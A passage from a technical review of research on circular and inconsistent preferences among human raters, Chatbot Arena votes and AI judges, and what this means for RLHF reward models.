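| Person | Sessions preferring X | Error rate | Contradictions within a session |
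|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers X but often errs | 100% | 30% | 42% |
| Changes preference but never errs | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Does some of both | 75% | 10% | 18% |

With three pairs, a person has one of eight true patterns in each session: six transitive orders and two cycles, one in each direction. Asking about each pair twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. The model uses the frequencies of these combinations to estimate three error rates and the proportion of sessions with each true pattern. To test for cycles, Birnbaum sets the proportions for both cycles to zero and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

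The experiment used the four sets from Butler and Pogrebna that had produced the most cycles. Students answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions, 60 times in all, within two hours. Two of the 24 students seemed to answer at random and were excluded. For 20 of the remaining 22, the most common true pattern was transitive. But seven showed significant evidence of a cycle at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true patterns.

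The individual results are more convincing than the total. The model estimated that one student had the same circular preference 95% of the time, in the direction that results from picking the more likely winner. Another student gave that cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the sets, and a transitive order on 113 of 120 occasions in the other two. The proportions of this student's choices that agreed with each comparison in the cycle must add up to at least 2.75, but the sum cannot exceed 2 for anyone who switches between transitive orders. Error is also a poor explanation, because the student was almost perfectly consistent.

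A third student mostly chose transitively for 21 sessions and then switched to a cycle in all four sets. Averaged over the 30 sessions, this student's shares added up to between 1.5 and 1.8, so the student would have passed the triangle test. The remaining four students had a cycle in the opposite direction 8% to 33% of the time.

Birnbaum also found that preferences changed gradually. On average, students contradicted themselves on 13.5% of repeated questions within a session and 18.1% between sessions, and most contradicted themselves more often when the sessions were further apart. This is strong evidence against the assumption that every choice is an independent random draw.

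The true-and-error model would underestimate students' errors if they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Its predictions also failed significantly for three of the 22 students, including the one who changed to a cycle, though the change is plain in that student's answers. Five students usually chose the safer gamble even when the other was better whatever happened, so the experiment may have encouraged simple habits that people wouldn't use elsewhere.

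Results also varied widely between the two experiments. Under Birnbaum's model, an estimated 51% of true patterns for the lotteries in the table above were cycles in the unexpected direction in Butler and Pogrebna's data, compared with 2% in the new data. The students came from different countries, and the new experiment used one draw to determine the prizes of both gambles. Either difference might have affected the results, so neither figure is a general rate of circular preference.

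### Why error, switching and real cycles look alike

Choice proportions by themselves can give the wrong answer in either direction. Birnbaum gives three examples:

| What the person does | X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X | Sum | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches equally among the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | fails | holds |
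| Always has the order XYZ, with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | holds | fails |
| Has a cycle, the reverse cycle and the order XYZ a third of the time each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | holds | holds |

The third person is the only one who ever has a circular preference, and also the only one who passes both tests. The second person fails the triangle inequality because they make the most errors when comparing X and Z, the best and worst options. With ordinary random error, that pair would be the easiest to judge. But a rater may well make the most errors on the pair with the largest gap if the difference between the two responses is hidden, as in Xing's example of a wrong date.

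Repeated questions help because they show which answers occur together, which the proportions leave out. Without repetition, more choices of the same kind may not settle the matter. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that a large class of nontransitive preferences produces exactly the same choice probabilities as a transitive model. In the transitive model, each option a has a fixed value vₐ, and the person picks the probabilities pₐ that maximize

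the sum of vₐpₐ over all options − C(p),

where C is a cost that depends on the probabilities. The proof requires, roughly, that an option's probability never falls when its value rises and everything else stays the same. It treats one set of options at a time, so the cost can differ between pairs, much like the defaults in Xing's model. The theorem doesn't make a strong cycle compatible with a single score per response. It shows that choices alone can't reveal whether the cycle comes from the values or from something else in the comparison. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using decision times or brain imaging as additional evidence.

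### What changes when a third option appears

Psychologists have found that adding a third option can change the choice between the first two. Suppose response A is accurate but long, and B is short but less accurate. Three effects are well known:

| Effect | Third response | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Less accurate and longer than A, but still more accurate than B | More people choose A |
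| Compromise | Even more accurate and even longer than A | A becomes the middle option and gains on B |
| Similarity | Almost the same as A | A loses more choices than B |

All three effects are differences between how people choose from two options and how they choose from three, so none can arise when a rater has seen only two responses. They could affect the rankings that OpenAI split into pairs. A response from an earlier comparison might also influence a rater who still remembers it.

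Butler and Pogrebna tested the effect of a third option by asking students to rank all three lotteries in each set. When students answered the same two-way question again, they gave the same answer 68% of the time. Of the choices that favoured the risky lottery Z over the safe lottery Y, only 47% matched the ranking, which also included X. Choices of X over Z matched the ranking 69% of the time, so the change in format alone doesn't explain the drop. Butler and Pogrebna say that attraction, compromise and similarity effects don't explain it either.

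Other effects need only two options, as when one response exposes an error in the other. Birnbaum describes an experiment by Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) that used unfamiliar attributes and missing information to make people judge an option differently depending on what they compared it with. Under the true-and-error model, 5 of 22 people showed significant evidence of the predicted cycle. Rating two answers on an unfamiliar subject is more like this task than like choosing between gambles whose numbers are all shown.

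### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters of AI responses keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response alone and asked the rater to explain the choice. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that labeled it as the rater's choice.

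Raters pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters pointed out none. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as the rater's choice, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness. The 9% figure may understate how much raters noticed, because it counts only explicit objections. Some of the reasons raters gave matched the response they had really chosen, and 40% of raters showed some awareness of the swaps, often only in a questionnaire at the end.

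The experiment is good evidence that raters' explanations can be unreliable, but weaker evidence about their choices. Each swap happened after the rater had chosen, so it did not change the recorded preference. A rater could easily forget which answer they chose and still choose it again. Wu didn't ask raters to compare the same pair again, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have changed their minds.

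In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. This experiment did not involve the human raters, and their failure to detect 91% of swaps does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when 10% of labels were reversed. When 50% were reversed, the labels contained no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of several responses worked no better than picking at random.

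Random reversals can't explain a cycle of majorities. If they affect fewer than half of the labels, they pull every probability towards one half but leave the same response ahead. With 10% of labels reversed, a majority of 73% becomes 68%. Reversals concentrated on particular pairs are more harmful. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Wu expects people to judge close choices least reliably, but the evidence for this comes from language models acting as judges.

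A direct test of whether one rater's choices form cycles would show that rater all three pairs of three responses to one prompt, twice in each of several sessions. Wu's experiment didn't do this, and the other experiments in this section didn't use AI responses.

### From gambles to text

The experiments with gambles establish that a person can have a stable circular preference, but they are much weaker evidence of how often raters have one. Tversky spaced the gambles to make small differences easy to ignore, and Birnbaum chose sets that had already produced many cycles. Small changes to the options can remove most of the effect. When Butler and Pogrebna changed the set in the table above so that Z had a lower minimum prize than X, and raised Z's top prize to compensate, cycles fell from 119 of 200 triples to 42. Cycles are probably less common among arbitrary responses from a language model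 than among these gambles, because the responses are not so carefully arranged and many differ clearly in overall quality.

Comparing texts could also produce cycles that comparing gambles doesn't. A gamble has two or three visible numbers, while a long answer has many qualities and may contain errors that a rater notices only when comparing it with a particular other answer. On the other hand, someone who chooses between similar gambles 60 times can settle into a simple rule, whereas a rater usually sees each pair once and may use different criteria for different prompts.

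Text is also harder to test, because raters may remember an answer despite the filler questions. Longer gaps between repetitions would reduce memory but give raters more time to change their minds. If the true-and-error model treated both answers as part of one session, it would count a change of mind as error.

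## Cycles in votes on chatbot answers

Most RLHF datasets could not show a cycle even if every rater had circular preferences, because developers rarely ask the same rater to compare every pair among three or more responses to one prompt, let alone repeatedly.

### What each dataset's format can reveal

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, stores each comparison as a conversation with two replies, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected". Two replies are too few to form a cycle. The public files also don't identify raters, so nobody can track one person's choices across prompts.

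OpenAI's rankings cover every pair of ranked responses, but one rater's ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if that rater's preferences do. If several raters ranked the same responses, their majority preferences could still form a cycle.

A third format takes preferences from votes that people cast for other reasons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, now in a second version called SHP-2, draws on 4.8 million responses from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that the dataset counts comment A as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. This rule cannot produce a cycle, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then C's cannot be above A's. The data would therefore look transitive whatever the readers' preferences were. A reader who votes for A may also never have read B.

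| Format | Example | Within-rater cycle | Between-rater cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | HH-RLHF | cannot appear | cannot appear |
| One ranking per rater | OpenAI's rankings | cannot appear | only if several raters rank the same responses |
| Preferences taken from vote totals | SHP-2 | cannot appear | cannot appear |
| Votes on pairs of chatbots | Chatbot Arena | cannot appear | only among chatbots, with prompts pooled |
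| Every pair of three or more responses, judged repeatedly by the same raters | none of the above | can appear | can appear |

### The cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes

On Chatbot Arena, a rater reads answers from two language models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains. Because the same models meet repeatedly on different prompts, the votes contain loops of models rather than loops of responses to one prompt.

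Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models and dropped the ties, which were 31% of the total. Xing then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and only the largest group of models that those pairs connect. This left 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 per pair. These pairs form 43 independent loops by the counting rule given earlier.

For each pair, Xing estimated the log odds from the votes, adding half a vote to each side so that a unanimous vote would not give an infinite value. Xing then used the Hodge decomposition to separate the part that scores can reproduce from the cyclic component, which made up 4.2% of the squared log odds.

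Some of the observed 4.2% must be noise. With 200 votes, an evenly matched pair will often come out at 53% to 47%, and such errors don't cancel around a loop. To estimate how much noise to expect, Xing used a parametric bootstrap, fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the real votes and then using the fitted probabilities to simulate the same number of votes for each pair, 2,000 times. The fitted probabilities have no cyclic component, so any that appears in the simulated votes comes from chance. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. Fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test comparing the scores with a separate probability for every pair gave a statistic of 70.6, compared with about 43 expected from chance alone (p = 0.007).

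This is fairly strong evidence that no set of scores fits these votes exactly. Log odds can fail to add up without any cycle of majorities, so it isn't evidence that any three models beat one another in a circle.

### How much the scores lose

The misfit is tiny. Xing measures it in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a separate probability for every pair. Much of this loss is again noise, because separate probabilities also fit random variation in the sample. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 70.6, which is only 27.6 more than chance would produce. Scaling the loss by 27.6/70.6 leaves about 0.0013 bits per vote.

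Predicting votes from the scores instead of the true probabilities loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly the same as predicting 50% for a pair whose true rate is 52%. After about 750 votes, the true probabilities would give the observed results only twice the likelihood that the scores give them. The loss is about 45 times as large, or 0.06 bits, in Xing's constructed example, where the fit puts the wrong response first. An average over all votes can still hide larger errors on particular pairs.

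The result depends partly on how the votes are analyzed. It remains significant if Xing requires 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). If Xing counts each tie as half a win for both sides, p rises to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant once the analysis also includes sparsely compared pairs. Xing suggests that the ties dilute the signal.

Xing also split the votes by type of prompt. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, compared with 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% for creative prompts, compared with 2.9%. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. Xing sees this order as suggestive support for the attention model, because coding answers are hard to evaluate. But answers to mathematical prompts can be hard to check too, and even the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

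### What pooling does to the log odds

Xing acknowledges that pooling the votes of many raters on many prompts can create a cyclic component by itself. Suppose that models A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 on coding prompts and equal scores on writing prompts, and that both kinds of prompt are equally common. One score per model fits the votes on each kind exactly. In the pooled votes, A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% and A beats C 69%. If one score per model also fit the pooled votes, the log odds of A beating C would be the sum of the other two, 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94, but they are only 0.80. With three kinds of prompt, pooling can even produce a full cycle, as three groups of voters do in the Condorcet paradox.

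A reward model could fit this example because its scores can differ between prompts. The Arena result is therefore more direct evidence against a single leaderboard score per chatbot than against a single reward per response. Pooling votes across prompts can also hide cycles, because opposite cycles on different prompts may cancel out.

### Votes between related models

Two larger sets of Arena votes point to a more specific reason why scores fail. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, and 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. They tested an old prediction from choice theory that people choose between two similar options more consistently than the options' overall appeal implies, because the few differences between them stand out. They didn't measure how common cycles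 were.

Their model multiplies the difference in scores by a factor k:

log odds of A over B = k(s(A) − s(B)).

For unrelated models k is 1, which is ordinary Bradley-Terry. Using pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, they estimated k for three kinds of related models:

| Relation between the two models | Votes from 2023–2024 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.23 |
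| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Different generations from one company | 1.12 | 1.16 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. The 2025 estimates are less certain, and each alone is barely distinguishable from 1, but they all differ from 1 in the same direction. A simpler check by Bakshi and colleagues supports this result. They compared each pair's direct log odds with the log odds implied by its results against shared opponents, which amounts to checking loops of three. For unrelated models in the older data, the direct log odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of the implied log odds, almost exactly the 1 that single scores require. For versions of the same model, they rose by 1.28.

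If raters had trouble noticing the differences between near-copies, as the attention model assumes, their votes should be closer to even than the scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite. Raters did declare more ties between related models (44% for versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated ones), so the decisive votes may have left out those who missed the differences. But the factors stay above 1 when the analysis includes ties, at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13 for the older votes.

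The wandering ideal point model fits the pattern better because it also makes a given advantage more decisive when two options are alike. In the 2025 data, similarity of wording predicted decisive votes better than family relations did, and once the model included wording, family relations added almost nothing. Differences between prompts do not fully explain the effect, because it persisted when each chatbot had a separate score for each of 20 topics. Disagreement among raters could still explain it, but we cannot tell from the votes whether it does.

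Neither uneven attention nor a factor k that varies between pairs produces a cycle of majorities by itself. Bakshi and colleagues also tried models that can represent cycles, but these hardly improved predictions of held-out votes. This is the best evidence so far that cycles among chatbots are weak, at least when prompts are pooled. A correction with four to six extra parameters did improve these predictions, mostly by modelling ties, but it barely changed the leaderboard order.

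Reward models might have a similar problem, because their training data mix pairs of responses from the same language model with pairs from two different models. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since Arena scores do not depend on the prompt.

### Cycles among AI judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses, both to rank chatbots and to supply training data. An AI judge can compare every pair in a set at little cost, so researchers have directly counted the cycles in its preferences.

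Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. If the judge's preferences are circular, the ranking depends on the baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the answers of three chatbots formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the chatbots were, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

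Position bias causes some of the cycles. A judge that always picks the first response it reads will choose A when shown A and B, B when shown B and C, and C when shown C and A. Xu and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, reversing the order changed at least one of the three choices on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias doesn't explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

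When GPT-4-Turbo's choices were averaged over all instructions, they contained no cycle among any three of the 20 chatbots. This shows how pooling can hide cycles that occur on single prompts. The absence of strong cycles on Chatbot Arena may likewise be no evidence of whether cycles occur on single prompts there.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave four AI judges eight summaries of each of 30 articles. The judges compared every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle for coherence, and up to two thirds did for fluency. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if cycles occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama-3.1-70B, which had that rate for coherence,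 had cycles on 33% of articles.

Mistral-Small's cycles were concentrated in certain articles. Half of the articles had at least one cycle, compared with about 90% if its 4.1% rate had been spread evenly. On one article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, more than the average of 14 that coin tosses would produce. The prompt named only one criterion at a time, so a conflict between criteria such as fluency and relevance is unlikely to be the cause.

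Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on questions that need long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If their rates cover only testable triples, a judge that chose at random would have a cycle rate of 50% instead of 25%.

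Two other papers, both about removing cycles, each count cycles in a different way. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of prompts with any cycle among four responses. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of responses that belong to a circular group, including groups that depend on ties.

| Source | AI judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
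|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | four models | triples of summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | triples of answers | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | triples of answers | 21–23% |
| Jahan and colleagues | three models | triples of answers | 4.7–15.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | five models | prompts with a cycle among four responses | 5–9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | responses in a circular group | 68% |

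The last figure can be high even when few triples are cycles. Yu and colleagues tested seven responses per question. If a judge ranks them consistently except for preferring the worst to the best, all seven belong to one circular group, though only 5 of the 35 triples are cycles. Liu and colleagues found cycles on 5% of prompts for GPT-5.2. Four responses form four triples, of which at most two can be cycles, so without ties that rate would mean only 1.3% to 2.5% of triples are cycles.

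These rates are not evidence of how often people have circular preferences. On the questions from Jahan and colleagues, Gemini's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's, although Gemini agreed with human choices 68% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. The human rate could differ from both, because judges that agree with people about equally often can have very different cycle rates. The rates also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions and on whether it may declare ties.

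Bakshi and colleagues ran a different test with AI judges, adding a near-copy of one answer to a choice between two. When they pooled the prompts, the copy took its votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the similarity effect predicts. Within single prompts, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

### Filtering out cycles as noise

When an AI judge supplies the comparisons for reinforcement learning, a cycle gives the model contradictory training signals. Liu and colleagues argue that most such cycles are random errors and that developers should remove them. Their method looks for an order of the responses that contradicts few of the judge's choices, discards the choices that conflict with that order, and rewards each response with its remaining wins minus losses.

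Suppose a judge compares four chatbot answers and prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D, and D to A. Counting wins alone would tie A with B, and C with D. Ranking the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst contradicts only the choice of D over A. If that choice is removed and each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses, the rewards are 2, 1, −1 and −2.

The method relies on errors appearing in more cycles than correct choices do. If A is truly best and D worst, a mistaken choice of D over A forms a cycle with every response that the judge correctly places between them. A correct choice can be part of a cycle only if the judge makes a mistake elsewhere. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the choices that the method discarded were errors, compared with 20% of all choices. But the simulations assumed that a true ranking exists and that errors are independent, so they show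 that the method finds random errors when such errors cause the cycles. Whether random errors cause the cycles in real comparisons is still disputed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could remove valid preferences if the cycles are genuine.

A model trained with the filtered rewards scored modestly higher on the benchmark Arena-Hard than one trained with plain win rates, 52.9 against 51.6. Fitting single scores by least squares, as in the Hodge decomposition, gave 52.5 without discarding any choices. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that discarding choices is better than fitting scores to all of them.

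A judge that produces fewer cycles isn't necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave one judge four different sets of instructions. The set that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) also had the lowest accuracy (77%), while the set that produced the most (6.7%) had the highest (86%). Cautious instructions led to more ties, which leave fewer choices to form a cycle.

Yu and colleagues filtered out about 20% of Qwen2.5-Max's comparisons and trained a smaller judge on the rest. The share of responses in circular groups fell from 64% to 51%, while removing a random 20% made little difference. Yet agreement with human choices rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Gupta and Kumar likewise found that removing cycles brought one judge's ranking of summaries closer to the human one, moved another's further away and didn't change the other two. They conclude that the cycles are "sparse noise", though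 elsewhere they call the cycles' concentration on a few articles "not random noise". Concentration alone doesn't show whether the cycles are noise, because random errors are also more common when summaries are close in quality.

Repeating questions helped Birnbaum tell real cycles from errors in people, but it is less informative with AI judges. A language model set to give its most probable answer will mostly give the same answer each time, whether that answer reflects a preference or a mistake, so researchers have to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the instructions.

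## Several criteria and disagreeing raters in RLHF data

Disagreement between raters is easier to find than a cycle because it takes only two people and one pair of responses. It can make a single score misleading even without a cycle. The harm depends on whether the prompt reveals which criterion a rater is using and whether some responses divide raters more than others.

### How often raters agree

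Two people who chose at random would agree on half of all pairs. OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement on HH-RLHF at about 63%. Where raters also indicate how strong a preference is, researchers often report weighted kappa instead. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and wide disagreements lower it more than narrow ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports low values for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per pair.

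| Dataset | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | people | helpfulness for some pairs, harmlessness for others | about 63% |
| MultiPref | four people per pair | overall preference, helpfulness, harmlessness | kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | three to five people per pair | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | kappa 0.39 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT models | several criteria | no human raters |

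Zhang and colleagues call a pair divisive if raters pick different responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. They find that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divisive. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so it understates how much the raters disagreed.

These figures don't show why raters differ. Wang and colleagues found raters on opposite sides in 46% of MultiPref pairs. The same rate would occur if one response in every pair were truly better, nobody declared a tie, and each of four raters independently picked the better one 86% of the time.

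### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of divisive pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The most common are:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
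| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

For a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, some raters preferred a 356-word list of things to consider and others preferred a 53-word reply.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters. Nearly any two answers differ in length, so someone looking for a cause of disagreement will often settle on length. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

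Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this more directly in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by keeping the responses fixed and varying the task. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF in two formats, with two students for each pair. In one format they compared the responses, and in the other they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Two students comparing the same pair gave the same answer (A, B or neither) 59% of the time, and their separate ratings implied the same answer 54% of the time.

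The pairs that divided the students in one format mostly didn't divide them in the other. The sets of strongly disputed items overlapped by only about a quarter, and the size of the disagreement correlated at just 0.2 between formats. If some pairs were ambiguous in themselves, they should have divided the students in both.

The students weren't very consistent with themselves either. A student's ratings of two responses agreed with their direct choice between them only 60% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 within a student across formats and 0.40 between students comparing the same pair. Part of the mismatch could come from context, since students saw the two responses together only in the direct comparison. But no student repeated the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain it too. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined,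 so students could apply different criteria.

AI labels don't reproduce this disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived labels from the probability that language models of up to 8 billion parameters assigned to each response. The models they compared agreed closely with one another, with kappa mostly above 0.8. Their disagreements were rarely on the pairs that people disagreed about.

### Borda count

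In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns when raters differ in ways the data don't record. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or main criterion. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

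This follows from the property, described earlier, that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Response A criticizes the plan bluntly, B makes the same criticism gently, and C is vague. Three of five raters value frankness and rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The other two dislike harshness and rank them B, C, A.

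| Choice | Share of raters | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the fit puts B first. Yet A is the favourite of three out of five raters, so most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B. These shares resemble those in Xing's example, where raters overlooked a difference between responses, but here every rater is consistent and overlooks nothing.

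B might still be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. That defence doesn't apply to an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the fit puts B first even though A has the highest average value and a majority prefers A to each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, while C is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. B comes first in the fit because it wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%.

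Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fit does rank responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response's value, independently of the others. That condition fails when one response is more divisive than another, as A is here.

How a developer collects labels also matters. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that if each pair has a single label, the fit gives the highest score to any response that wins all its comparisons. Replacing the five raters' votes on each pair with the majority choice would therefore put A first.

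Usually, though, only one rater labels each pair, and the winner according to the labels may not be the majority's choice. If a different randomly chosen rater judged each pair in the business-plan example, A would win both its comparisons 36% of the time and B would win both of its comparisons 40% of the time. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels would form a cycle, although no rater has circular preferences and neither does the majority.

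### Helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF

In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the criterion as an input.

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels, the missing criterion made little difference because the models learned to infer it from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful answers, while most in the helpfulness set were ordinary requests. A single score can still work with several criteria if the prompt shows which one applies.

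To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human rater's 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The researchers then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied with the request.

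| Training labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with a cautious choice from a range of scores | 13% | 66% |

For the last row, the reward model gave each response a distribution of scores, and the researchers compared responses by a score near the bottom of that distribution. This penalizes a response that is good by one criterion and terrible by another. When they used the average of the same distribution, the unsafe response scored higher 32% of the time, so the improvement came from using the low score.

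The distributions also gave an estimate of how much hidden context matters. In one version of the model, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness labels, 77% on harmlessness labels and 53% on both. AI labels alone probably don't explain the drop, because all three training sets contained them. But the measure can't distinguish conflicting criteria from random error, since random labels would lower it too.

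This is good evidence that mixing hidden criteria can harm a reward model, but weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF data, because the researchers had to hide the criterion themselves to produce the effect.

### How far criteria agree

The HelpSteer2 dataset records several criteria separately, but its helpfulness score is to a large extent a score for correctness. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Squaring the first figure shows that correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness, compared with about 73% in the earlier HelpSteer dataset.

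Verbosity hardly correlates with helpfulness, yet it was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified in the same dataset. Both results could arise if some raters want more detail and others want less, because their preferences would cancel out in the average. They could also arise if most raters prefer a moderate length, since a correlation measures only a straight-line trend. Only the first explanation would be a problem for a scalar reward model.

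Correlations in UltraFeedback would not help decide between these explanations, because its labels come from GPT, and an AI judge may combine criteria differently than people do.

### Looking for independent dimensions

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to recover separate criteria from ordinary comparisons. They use 550,000 pairs of responses from several sources, including human labels from HH-RLHF and GPT labels from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model represents each response as a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen one's.

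Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction gives a separate way to score responses, and a weighted mix of them can represent a particular user or criterion.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the first direction alone was about as accurate as an ordinary single score trained on the same data (73.5% versus 73.3% with the smaller of two reward models). Other directions did better on particular criteria. One reached 96% on humour, compared with 69% for the single score. Results improved as more directions were added, up to about 100 directions.

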